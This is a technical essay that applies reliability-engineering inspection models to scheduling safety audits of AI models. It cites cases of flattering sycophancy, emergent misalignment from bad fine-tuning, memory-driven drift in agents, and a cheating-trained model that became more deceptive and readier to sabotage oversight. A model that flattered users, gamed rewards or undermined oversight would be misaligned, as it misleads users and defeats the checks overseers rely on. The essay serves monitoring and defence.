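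The loss per day is as uncertain as the failure rate, and an error in it has the same effect, because the formula contains only the product of the two. The daily loss may also vary. If people who discover that a model has stopped refusing tell others, the harm could grow faster than the delay. Suppose a delay of x days causes a loss of a·x². The average loss per failure is then aT²/3, and the best interval becomes the cube root of 3c1/(2La). This interval is less sensitive to errors in L than the one for a constant daily loss, and a hundredfold error shifts it by a factor of about 4.6.

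### Uneven schedules and unknown failure rates

Equal intervals are the best schedule only when the failure rate is constant (Adachi and Nishida, 1983, *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance*). For other cases, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan gave a procedure that starts with a guess at the time of the first check and calculates each later time from the previous two. If the gaps between checks start to grow or turn negative, the engineer adjusts the guess and starts again. The procedure works only when the best gaps get shorter with age, so it cannot handle a falling failure rate.

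Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, found a simpler way by treating checks as so frequent that a smooth density n(t), the number of checks per unit of time, can describe them. Around time t, the gap between checks is then about 1/n(t), and a failure waits about half that long. With h(t) for the failure rate and S(t) for the probability of surviving to age t, the expected cost is

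∫ S(t) [c1·n(t) + c2·h(t)/(2n(t))] dt

To minimise the total, one can minimise the bracket separately at each age, which gives

n(t) = √(c2·h(t)/(2c1))

This is the square-root rule with the current failure rate in place of L. If the rate is a hundred times higher just after a release than a month later, checks should be ten times as frequent just after the release.

The table below applies Keller's formula to the three Weibull curves from the discussion of failure rates. Each curve has a scale of 1,000 hours, and a check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure.

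| Shape k | Failure rate | Gaps before the first, second and third checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls with age | 80, 121 and 144 hours |
| 1 | Constant | 141, 141 and 141 hours |
| 2 | Rises with age | 282, 166 and 139 hours |

The approximation adds little to the expected cost. Kaio and Osaki compared the exact method with three shortcuts, one of them based on Keller's density, for an item with a mean life of 200 hours and a rising failure rate. The first check came after 123 hours in the exact schedule and 114 in the density-based one, but the expected costs were 95.1 and 95.5. They concluded that people should use whichever method is most convenient. In *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, Chipoyera (2017) found that even equally spaced checks over a fixed period may not seriously reduce profit for items with Weibull lifetimes. The choice between these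 schedules matters far less than a hundredfold uncertainty about L.

All these methods require a failure distribution, and an auditor of a new kind of model may not have one. For this case, Keller gave a *minimax* schedule, which minimizes the worst-case cost. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) extended his approach to checks that take time or sometimes miss a failure.

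The reasoning is easiest to follow over a fixed period H in which one failure may happen at any moment, or not at all. A failure at time t costs c1·N(t) + c2/(2n(t)), where N(t) is the number of checks so far. If this sum were higher at some moments than at others, the auditor could reduce the worst case by moving checks towards the expensive moments. The best schedule therefore makes the sum the same throughout, and solving for the density gives

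n(t) = ½ √(c2/(c1(H − t)))

The schedule contains √(c2·H/c1) checks, and its worst-case cost is √(c1·c2·H).

For the 500,000-dollar audit and a loss of 1 million dollars a day, this means 27 audits in a year and a worst case of about 13.5 million dollars. The gaps between audits start at 27 days, shrink to 19 by the middle of the year and are about 8 a month before the end. They shrink because the developer has already paid for more audits by the time a late failure occurs, so the failure has to be found sooner to keep the total from rising. This pattern results from fixing an end date and gives no reason to expect more failures in December.

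Keller's original method can also fail when the end date is fixed. In *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon*, Viscolani (1991) examined two textbooks that had cut off Keller's problem at a chosen time. In their version, checks add to the cost only if the item fails before that time. Checks near the end then add almost nothing to the cost, so the method keeps adding them and never reaches a best schedule. A developer who plans audits up to a model's retirement date should therefore include the cost of auditing a model that never fails, as the minimax calculation above does.

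A fixed schedule also relies on the inspected party not preparing for the checks. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) gives the example of a taxpayer who would start paying just before each inspection, and proposes random inspections for such cases. Random inspections at a constant average rate leave a failure undetected for twice as long on average as equally frequent, evenly spaced ones.

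### Safeguards that face constant demand

A model's safeguards, such as refusals and filters, are protective devices, and each harmful request is a demand on them. Ahmadi and Ghodrati (2013), in *Optimum Failure Finding Inspection During Extended Operation Life*, study such devices in aircraft and railway equipment. They calculate the expected cost of accidents between two inspections by multiplying the cost of one accident, the demand rate, and the expected time the device is unavailable. In the square-root rule, c2 would then be the demand rate D times the harm from one unprotected demand. The assumed loss of 1 million dollars a day could represent 1,000 harmful requests a day that each do 1,000 dollars of harm, or one request a day that does 1 million dollars of harm.

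Those two cases have the same best interval, but they differ in how much protection the checks give. Suppose a safeguard fails at a random moment between two checks that are T apart. The time left until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. If demands arrive at random at rate D, the chance that none arrives in a remaining time u is e^(−Du). Averaging over u gives (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT), so the chance that at least one demand arrives before the next check is

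1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)

DT is the average number of demands in a whole interval.

| DT | Chance of at least one demand before the next check | Average number of demands in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 500 |

A standby pump may belong in the first row. If it seizes, a mechanic will probably find the fault before anyone needs the pump, and halving the inspection interval roughly halves the risk. Regular checks can therefore prevent most of the accidents that hidden failures would cause.

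A heavily used model belongs in the last row or far below it. With monthly audits, DT reaches 1,000 if only 33 harmful requests arrive per day among all its users. If the safeguard fails, harmful requests will almost certainly get through before the next audit. Auditing a hundred times as often, about every seven hours, still leaves a 90 percent chance that at least one gets through. The developer would have to audit about every four minutes to match the pump's 4.8 percent. For such a model, the number of failures a year that lead to some harm is almost equal to the failure rate L, whatever the interval, and audits only limit how long the harm lasts.

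Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. If a model begins to give poor medical advice, each bad answer adds a little damage, and cutting the average number of bad answers from 500 to 5 removes 99 percent of it. If a model gives one capable person usable instructions for a weapon, the first answer may do most of the damage, and the audit schedule then makes little difference. The developer would have to lower L by testing updates before release, or add a second safeguard that is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first.

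Ahmadi and Ghodrati describe the accident as a combination of a hidden failure and a demand that makes it evident. When the main pump fails and the standby does not start, the crew knows at once, so each hidden failure leads to at most one accident before someone discovers it. But people who get a forbidden answer from a model have no reason to report it, and may have good reasons to keep quiet. The failure can therefore stay hidden through hundreds of demands, and the harm adds up until someone checks the model and finds the failure.

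### Rollback as repair

The calculations so far have treated a repaired item as new. Ahmadi and Ghodrati list five possible states after a repair: as good as new, as bad as old, somewhere between the two, better than new, and worse than old. They assume their own equipment is as bad as old after a repair, because cleaning or adjusting a worn part makes it work again but doesn't undo its ageing. This assumption matters a great deal for an ageing item. In one of their examples, the failure rate rises with the square of age, and inspections take place every 900 flight hours. The average unavailability is close to zero in the first interval but rises to about 11 percent as the item approaches 10,000 hours.

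The best inspection interval also depends on whether the check itself renews the unit. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, first assumes that a standby generator is as good as new after each inspection, then drops the assumption as implausible. In his example, a check costs 3 dollars, a repair costs 30, the power supply fails six times a year on average, and a generator that does not work when the power fails costs 150. For a generator with a mean life of 2,000 hours, the best interval is 439 hours if each check renews it and 594 if the check leaves its age unchanged. Here, a check that renews the generator does more good for the same 3 dollars, so it is worth doing more often. The order can reverse. If the mean life is 4,000 hours and a generator that does not work when the power fails costs 350 dollars, the best interval is 554 hours with renewal and 503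 without.

An audit leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it does not renew the model. The counterpart of a repair is usually a *rollback*, in which the developer restores an earlier saved version. A repaired machine may still contain worn parts, but the restored weights are identical, bit for bit, to those that passed the earlier audit. The developer also knows many of the old version's faults from its months of handling requests, whereas a new engine may still have early failures to come.

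A rollback restores only what the developer saved. The restored model may run with a different system prompt, tools and filters, and with memories that users built up with the newer version. People may have found ways around its safeguards since it was last in service, and it will lack any corrections the developer made in the meantime. The weights are as good as new, but the whole system can be in any of the five states, including worse than old.

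The process that produced the failure may also be unchanged. Suppose a faulty reward signal pushed a model towards harmful compliance. If the developer restores last week's weights and resumes training with the same reward, the failure is likely to return. The failure rate per update depends on how the developer trains and tests the model, which a rollback does not change. It may then be reasonable to assume a constant rate after repair, with each new update as risky as the one before. But a developer who has just seen a failure has learned that L may be higher than expected, and should probably shorten the interval until there is evidence that the cause is gone.

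Saved versions also let a developer find out when a failure began. Engineers can't do this with a seized pump, because they can't go back and test it in its earlier condition, but a developer who keeps every version of a model can test any of them later. If an audit finds a failure after 430 updates, and the failure persisted once it appeared, the developer can test the middle version, rule out the half of the updates that can't contain the change, and repeat. About nine tests identify the update that caused the failure. This shows exactly how long the failure lasted and provides the kind of dated record that someone could use to estimate L.

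Rollback is mostly available to developers, because customers depend on the provider to keep old versions running. With open-weight models, however, customers can keep an old version as long as they like, but the developer cannot recall a faulty one that people have already downloaded.

### How long known failures lasted

Developers' accounts of two episodes in 2025 give dates that show how long each failure lasted. OpenAI described one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a rollback, which took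 about 24 hours. The failure lasted about three days before the first countermeasure and up to five days in total.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good, and tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so repeating them every 20 hours would not have shortened the delay.

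Anthropic gave a similar account in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Three overlapping faults lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic corrected it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September, with the fix reaching all platforms later that month | 30 days |
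| A server setting corrupted some output, for example with Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler error affected how the model chose its next word | 25 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | 10 and 18 days |

These times run until correction, so discovery took less time. The fault that lasted longest was also the hardest to see initially, because at first it affected only 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of them. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because the models often recover well from isolated mistakes.

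Both episodes involved drift. OpenAI had changed the weights of GPT-4o, but Anthropic's faults came from the software and servers that ran its models. An auditor who tested a saved copy of Anthropic's weights on other equipment would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Neither episode fully meets the definition of a hidden failure, because ordinary users noticed a change and their complaints helped the developers find the cause. A weakened refusal would attract few such complaints and could easily last until the next audit that tests for it. With such an audit every 90 days, the average wait would be 45 days.

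## How much warning a developing failure gives

The calculations for hidden failures assume that an item works until some moment and has failed from then on. For parts that decline gradually, such as turbine blades that work loose, the inspection interval depends instead on how long the decline is detectable before the part fails.

For example, one function of an aircraft tyre's tread is to protect the body of the tyre so that a workshop can retread it. Nowlan and Heap count it as a functional failure when the tread is too worn to do this. To prevent that, an airline picks a wear level that still leaves the body unharmed and treats it as the potential failure, the first detectable stage of the failure. Choosing the level takes some judgement, because a tyre begins to wear on its first landing. The time from the potential failure to the functional failure is the *warning interval*, which engineers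 call the P-F interval.

How close together such checks must be depends on how long a developing failure is detectable, not on how often the part fails. Suppose one part fails about once a year and another about once in fifty years, and both show a detectable crack for two weeks before failing. Monthly checks would miss more than half of the failures in either part. The failure rate still affects whether the checks are worth doing.

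A model could have a warning interval, as in the earlier example of five monthly audits that found harmful compliance rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 percent against a limit of 1 percent. Suppose the developer treats 0.7 percent as a potential failure, and the rate rises in a straight line between audits. The rate passes 0.7 percent ten days after the second audit and 1 percent ten days after the third, so the warning interval is a month, and the third audit finds the problem ten days before the rate reaches the limit. For this to work, the audit must be precise enough to distinguish 0.7 percent from 0.4 percent. With 1,000 fresh requests per audit, the standard error at 0.7 percent is about 0.26 percentage points, which is too large to separate the two reliably.

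### Fitting the checks inside the warning interval

In the worst case, a defect becomes detectable just after a check. The next check finds it one inspection interval later, and the owner then needs time to respond. If T is the inspection interval, R the response time and W the warning interval, the owner can prevent the failure only if

T + R ≤ W

Warning intervals differ from one unit to the next. If the failure is dangerous, W should be the shortest credible warning interval. For example, if a part gives 10 to 30 days of warning and takes 3 days to replace, the checks should be at most 7 days apart. An owner who used the average of 20 days would check every 17 days, and a part with only 10 days of warning could become defective and fail between two checks. If a failure costs only money, Nowlan and Heap accept a looser schedule, as long as finding and correcting defects costs less than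 the failures would.

A common shortcut is to set the time between checks at half the warning interval. Reliabilityweb's *rcm on condition task interval determination* calls this the conventional wisdom of reliability-centered maintenance (RCM), and for readers without data on warning intervals, it points to a method in John Moubray's book *Reliability-Centered Maintenance II*. ReliaMag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals* also traces the practice to RCM, and mentions a quarter of the interval as an alternative for critical equipment.

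The shortcut of checking at half the warning interval is meant to allow two checks before a defect becomes a failure. If the first check finds the defect, at least half the warning interval remains for a response. If the first check misses it, the second may come just before the failure, too late to respond. Halving therefore provides either a guaranteed response time or a second chance to find the defect, but it can't guarantee both.

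Half the interval can also be too long. If the shortest warning is 10 days and a response takes 8, the checks have to be 2 days apart, not 5. Assetivity's *Introduction to the PF interval* therefore recommends starting from the response time, and looking for another technique if the response takes longer than the warning lasts. For an AI model, the response includes confirming the result, deciding what to do and making the technical repair. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours once it began, so a one-day warning would have been too short for a rollback to prevent the failure.

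Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for this kind of check. A mechanic must be able to detect reduced resistance to a specific kind of failure, a defined condition must count as a potential failure, and the time from potential to functional failure must be reasonably consistent. The last condition is the hardest to meet when nobody has watched many failures develop.

The interval can also shrink as the damage grows. On one Boeing 747 engine, mechanics inspected the vanes that guide hot gas into the turbine at 600 hours. If a burn hole was no larger than half an inch square, they inspected the vanes again after 600 more hours. A hole of up to three quarters of an inch reduced the interval to 200 hours, and one of up to an inch reduced it to 75. If the damage was close to the front edge of the vane, the aircraft was allowed a single extension of at most 30 flying hours to return to base. A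 developer could similarly audit a model monthly while its harmful compliance rate is 0.4 percent and weekly once it reaches 0.7 percent, if its test can measure the difference.

### The delay-time model

Sometimes warning intervals vary, with no clear minimum. The delay-time model, which the operational researcher A. H. Christer developed in the 1980s, handles this by treating the warning interval as a random quantity. *Inspection Interval for Maximum Future Reliability Using the Delay Time Model* (Cerone, 1990) defines the *delay time* as the time from when an inspection could first detect a defect to when the item fails. The model assumes that inspections do no harm and find every defect present, and that the owner restores an item to new condition as soon as an inspection finds a defect.

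Suppose defects arise at random moments between checks that are T apart, and delay times are exponentially distributed with mean m. The share of defects that become failures before anyone finds them then has the same formula as the chance that a harmful request reaches a failed safeguard before the next audit, with 1/m in place of the demand rate:

share = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

The table below compares this share with the share under two variations. In the first, every defect has the same delay m. In the second, delays are exponential, but the owner takes m/4 to respond, during which the item stays in service and can still fail.

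| Interval between checks | Exponential delays | Every delay exactly m | Exponential delays, response time m/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/2 | 21% | 0% | 39% |
| m | 37% | 0% | 51% |
| 2m | 57% | 50% | 66% |
| 10m | 90% | 90% | 92% |

Checking at half the warning interval prevents every failure if all delays are the same and the response is quick enough. If delays are exponentially distributed with mean m and checks are m/2 apart, a fifth of the defects still become failures, because many delays are much shorter than the mean. To reduce that share to 5 percent, checks would have to be about m/10 apart, even with an instant response. This is why Nowlan and Heap ask for a consistent warning interval. When checks are 10m apart, the distribution of delays hardly matters, because nearly all defects become failures before a check under either assumption.

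In one of Cerone's examples, a defect is equally likely to arise at any moment in the first 10 units of time, and it leads to a failure after an average delay of 2 units. With no checks, the item has a 40 percent chance of reaching time 8 without failing. One check at the best moment, 4.9, raises this to 51 percent, and four evenly spaced checks raise it to 69 percent. The exact timing matters little, since a single check at time 4 does almost as well as one at 4.9.

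An auditor needs W or m to apply either rule to a drifting model. No study has measured them for deployed models across many updates, but some experiments follow a model as its behaviour gets worse.

### How quickly fine-tuning can erode alignment

Most of these experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the point in training at which this happens. They fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in 43 steps of 128 examples each. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on secure code instead.

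The researchers saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10. A checkpoint counted as safe if the model trained on insecure code did not score significantly worse than its twin.

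Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of twelve models twice, with different random seeds. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. In these seven runs, the last safe checkpoints came at steps 8, 8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36 of about 40. They give the typical range as steps 8 to 24, but only four of the seven runs fall within it. They also say that checkpoints were five steps apart, but all seven numbers are multiples of four, so each could be off by a few steps.

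These numbers count from the start of training to the last checkpoint before the test could detect any misalignment, so they give the approximate position of the potential failure, not the warning interval. The warning interval would run from there to the step at which the model broke a stated limit, but the experiment had no such limit. In one of the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the gap between the model and its twin stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. The model might therefore have broken a strict limit within one or two checkpoints of the first sign. Measuring the interval properly would require testing the model at every step around that point.

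Nowlan and Heap's third condition, a consistent warning interval, also seems unlikely to hold. Nobody has measured this interval directly, but even the onset of misalignment varied widely between repeated runs. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, with the same data and settings. Llama-3.1-70B became misaligned in only one of its two runs.

By the last safe checkpoint, the models had learned on average 93 percent of the insecure coding that the data taught them. A test for insecure code might have revealed a problem before the broader misalignment appeared, but a developer would have needed a reason to run it. Truthfulness was a less useful sign. Five of the runs eventually showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness on a public test called TruthfulQA. The loss of truthfulness came later than the misalignment in three of them, at the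 same checkpoint in one, and earlier in one.

The warning time was shorter with other data. All twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the sentence test, on average after learning only about 39 percent of the task. They attribute this to the overlap between bad advice about patients and test questions about harm. A warning interval estimated from one kind of bad data may therefore be far too long for another.

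### Drift without any training

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents based on seven models save notes from completed tasks and retrieve three for each new task, while the weights stayed fixed. The notes came only from harmless tasks. In a simulated household, they tested the agents every 20 steps with harmful instructions and recorded the *attack success rate*, the share of these instructions that an agent carried out.

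The rate rose sharply in the early steps for all seven models, then levelled off, and none returned to its starting level. Safety declined further in longer runs of up to 800 steps. The table below gives the rates before and after the agents built up their memories, for the five models with figures from both the household test and a web browsing test.

| Model | Household: before | Household: after | Web: before | Web: after |
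|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 27.9% | 37% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 36.8% | 17% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 32.3% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 27.9% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 24.5% | 65% | 79% |

Some of the changes are small enough to be noise, but all ten go in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the retrieved notes with longer standing instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. The rates then stayed close to their original levels, so the content of the notes caused the changes. Most of the notes described how to complete a task, which seems to have made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused.

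The experiment has two problems as a source of warning intervals. The agents carried out between 16 and 65 percent of the harmful instructions before they had any memories, so they would have failed almost any strict requirement from the start. And if most of the rise happened within the first 20 steps, tests 20 steps apart could not show how gradual it was. The shape of the curve is still useful for scheduling, and suggests testing an agent soon after its memory starts to fill, when behaviour changes fastest, and less often later. The repair may also be quick, because removing the notes largely undid the change.

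A failure can also develop within a single long task. In *OpenART Arena* (August 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues altered the environments agents were working in and recorded when each agent first read the altered material and when it first acted unsafely. Over 10,000 runs, the median gap was 37 actions, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 20 to 66. The agents typically read the material 23 percent of the way through the task and acted unsafely at 64 percent.

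This comes closest to a measured delay time. An exponential distribution with a median of 37 has a mean of about 53, and its middle half runs from 15 to 74. The observed gaps vary a little less than that. By the exponential approximation, about 9 percent of defects would become failures before a check caught them if checks came every 10 actions, and 28 percent would if checks came every 37.

Both percentages apply only if a check can detect the problem as soon as the agent has read the altered material. Chen and colleagues knew where the alteration was because they had made it. An ordinary monitor would have to detect that something in the agent's surroundings was wrong, or wait until the agent's plans began to change, so the usable warning is probably shorter than 37 actions. The sample also includes only runs that ended in an unsafe action after a delay, so it can't show how often altered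 material does no harm and a warning would be a false alarm.

### From steps to clock time

None of these studies measured the warning in hours or days. The conversions below depend on assumed speeds.

| Measured span | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 24 fine-tuning steps | 30 seconds per step, in one training job | 4 to 12 minutes |
| 8 to 24 fine-tuning steps | One step per release, with a release every five hours | 1.7 to 5 days |
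| 8 to 24 fine-tuning steps | One step per week | 8 to 24 weeks |
| 20 steps of an agent with memory | 5 tasks a day, for one user | 4 days |
| 20 steps of an agent with memory | 500 tasks a day, with a shared memory | About 1 hour |
| 37 actions within a task | 5 seconds per action | About 3 minutes |
| 37 actions within a task | 1 minute per action | 37 minutes |

The rows for agents with memory assume that each step is one task. The rows for fine-tuning show the time until misalignment becomes detectable, and the warning interval after that could be shorter. Assuming one step per release is also generous for a company like Cursor, which probably takes many steps for each new version of its coding model.

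A training step is a poor unit for comparing training runs. Eight of Schreiber and Goldstein's steps use about 1,000 examples. In the GPT-4o experiments that OpenAI's researchers published in 2025, it took 35 steps to use about as many examples as one of Schreiber and Goldstein's. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 percent of the default learning rate, the model ended up with about three quarters less misalignment but kept nearly 98 percent of its performance on the coding task. A warning interval measured in steps therefore applies only to the training recipe it was measured on.

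A warning of a few minutes may be enough during training, because a developer can pause the job at each checkpoint, run tests for as long as necessary, and then continue or go back to an earlier checkpoint. No user is exposed to the model during the pause, so a slow response only uses computing time and delays training. By contrast, an aircraft engine with a cracked part cannot be paused for inspection in flight.

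If the developer releases each version as soon as it is ready, users are exposed to any failure in it. Suppose a new version comes out every five hours and misalignment becomes detectable three versions before it exceeds the limit, which gives a warning interval of 15 hours. If confirming a problem and rolling back take a day, no audit schedule can prevent the failure. If the developer can restore the previous version within an hour, testing every 14 hours would be just enough, and testing every version would leave a wide margin.

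### Reading a model's internals

Behaviour tests detect misalignment only when it affects an answer, but a signal inside the model might appear earlier and give more warning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) provide the best-known evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each associated with a certain kind of content. Of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features, one they call the "toxic persona" was especially closely connected with misalignment. It normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made misaligned versions give fewer.

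Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers in different proportions. They tested each model with 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment. Models trained on bad health advice began giving misaligned answers when 25 percent of the data was bad, and models trained on insecure code did so at 75 percent. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 percent, where both kinds of model still scored 0 percent for misaligned answers.

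In this experiment, the internal signal appeared at a lower share of bad data than the bad behaviour did. Each share was tested on a separate, fully trained model, so the results do not show that the signal rises earlier during a single training run. The gap would provide a warning interval if the data got worse slowly. If a company retrained the same starting model every month, and the share of bad health advice in its data rose by five percentage points each time, the signal could give a warning four months before the share reached 25 percent. If the share jumped from 0 to 30 percent in one month, the signal and the bad behaviour would appear together.

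The internal signal may have seemed early partly because the behaviour test was weak. A score of 0 percent on 44 questions does not rule out rare misbehaviour or misbehaviour of another kind. Wang and colleagues also found the feature more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model too scored 0 percent, but other behaviour tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

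The feature could also raise false alarms. Nowlan and Heap define a potential failure as a condition that indicates a functional failure is imminent. The models trained on 5 percent bad data had finished training and still scored 0 percent, so nothing indicates that they were about to fail. A developer who stopped every update that activated the feature might reject many harmless ones. To set a useful threshold, the developer would need to know how often a given rise in the feature leads to a breach of the limit, and how long that takes.

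Wang and colleagues say their task was easier than a real audit because they already knew what the misalignment looked like, ordinary questions could elicit it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the same set of features to remain usable. After longer training, an auditor might need other tools. They did find that the toxic persona was among the 100 features that rose most on the training data, without the misalignment questions, but someone would still have to look through those features and recognise which one mattered.

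According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Fierro and Roger showed that the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's weights can reveal emergent misalignment during training, without behaviour tests. That would be closer to a true early warning, but the evidence comes only from models with about 7 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent misalignment in models with fewer than 200 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on insecure code.

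An internal check can be useful even if it gives no earlier warning, because it can take little compute. For the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the activity of the most relevant features on a single prompt was enough to separate the aligned from the misaligned. A developer could read such a signal after every training step and run the full behaviour test only when it rises. This makes it easier to keep T + R below W by shortening T rather than lengthening W. Most customers cannot do the same because they can see a model's answers but not its internal activity.

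### From bad data to ordinary updates

Developers would not normally fine-tune a product on 5,400 examples of insecure code, so the laboratory results should be applied to ordinary updates with care. They mainly show how fast alignment can be lost. A few dozen training steps can be enough, so a developer who takes thousands of steps between audits cannot assume that a problem will be visible at one audit and still harmless at the next. The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Seven of the twelve open-weight models never became even occasionally misaligned by Schreiber and Goldstein's measure, despite being trained on deliberately bad code.

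That measure also misses some losses of safety that an auditor of ordinary updates would want to know about. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a twin fine-tuned on secure code to isolate the effect of the insecure code, so if both became less safe than the original model, the shared loss would cancel out. They cite work by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning alone increased harmful responses by 6.51 percent in one class of models. A checkpoint that counts as safe in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment might therefore fail a fixed limit on harmful compliance.

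Harmless data can also affect a model quickly. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text. A version without safety training already tended to suggest suicide to vulnerable users, and harmless data made this worse. These effects were milder than the effects of training on bad advice, but they are better evidence of what might go wrong in a normal update. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents became less safe after only harmless tasks.

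Many production systems also learn by reinforcement, from a score instead of example answers. When Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a score that rewarded bad answers, misalignment increased as training progressed. A developer would not choose such a score on purpose, but a flawed one can have a similar effect. Cursor's score, for example, made its coding model increasingly likely to ask questions instead of editing. Cursor noticed the trend while it was still developing, so this is one of the few known cases in which an ordinary update process gave usable warning.

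Whether a failure gives any warning can also depend on who is checking. Suppose a model loses its refusals between steps 8 and 12 of a 40-step training run, and the provider releases only the final version. The provider could have seen the change at several checkpoints. Its customers go directly from a model that meets the requirement to one that does not, so their warning interval is zero, however gradual the change was during training.

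## Inspections that miss failures

The calculations so far have assumed that a check finds any failure that is present, but real checks miss some. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a check finds a failure that is present. Engineers who inspect ageing structures express p as a function of the size of the damage, as *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020) explains. For an AI model, p depends partly on the number of test questions. Suppose a model has begun to comply with 1.5 percent of harmful requests, and an auditor raises an alarm at the first compliant answer. The detection probability is then 78 percent for a test with 100 fresh requests and 26 percent for a test with 20.

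If misses are independent, a failure that has escaped one check is as likely as any other to come to light at the next. Berrade, Cavalcante and Scarf, in *Maintenance scheduling of a protection system subject to imperfect inspection and replacement*, assume this for a safety device on a machine that makes drinks cartons. A failure that starts at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next check. Finding it takes 1/p checks on average, which adds 1/p − 1 further waits of length T, so

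mean hidden time = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Detection probability | Mean hidden time | Interval that does as well as a perfect check every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5T | 30 days |
| 0.9 | 0.61T | 25 days |
| 0.5 | 1.5T | 10 days |
| 0.1 | 9.5T | 1.6 days |

If each check has a probability p = 0.5 of finding a failure, failures stay hidden on average three times as long as they would with perfect checks. An owner can make up for that by checking three times as often, but only because each check is a new chance to find the failure.

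### Faults that a test cannot reveal

Water companies use isolation valves to close off a stretch of pipe after a leak or contamination. Alberti, Cavalcante and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the quality of maintenance of a protection system*, describe how inspectors at a Brazilian company try to close each valve and watch the pressure downstream. A valve that is starting to fail may be stiff, but how stiff it feels depends on the inspector's strength, so one inspector may notice what another missed. The valve may also let a little water through, but the pressure gauges do not register such small amounts, so every inspector misses this sign, however often the company inspects the valve.

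Some tests are designed to check for only some failures. A shutdown valve at a chemical plant normally stays open, and closing it completely can stop production, so operators often move it 15 or 20 percent of the way and back. This shows whether the valve is stuck but not whether it would leak when closed. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, show how to estimate the *test coverage*, the share of the failure rate that a test can reveal. In their example, the partial movement reveals all failures to start moving (32 percent of the total), all delayed starts (16 percent), and 70 percent of slow closures (which are 24 percent of the total). It reveals none of the leaks or incomplete closures that make up the rest, so the coverage is 65 percent. They then multiply this by 0.89, a factor from a checklist about how far operators can trust the test's readings, which lowers the coverage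 to about 58 percent.

Failures outside the coverage last until an overhaul or replacement removes them, or until someone needs the valve. If C is the coverage and M the time between overhauls, the earlier rule for hidden failures becomes

unavailable fraction ≈ C·L·T/2 + (1 − C)·L·M/2

Suppose an item with a two-year working life fails at a rate of L = 0.1 a year, and its owner tests it every 0.1 years with a test that can reveal 80 percent of failures. Failures the test can reveal go undetected for an average of 0.4 percent of the item's life and the others for 2 percent, a total of 2.4 percent. Testing twice as often lowers the total only to 2.2 percent. Adding one complete test halfway through the item's life instead would lower it to 1.4 percent.

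Rausand and Lundteigen mention that people also use "coverage" for the chance that a test finds any given failure, but they don't pursue the difference between the two meanings. That difference matters a great deal when setting an interval.

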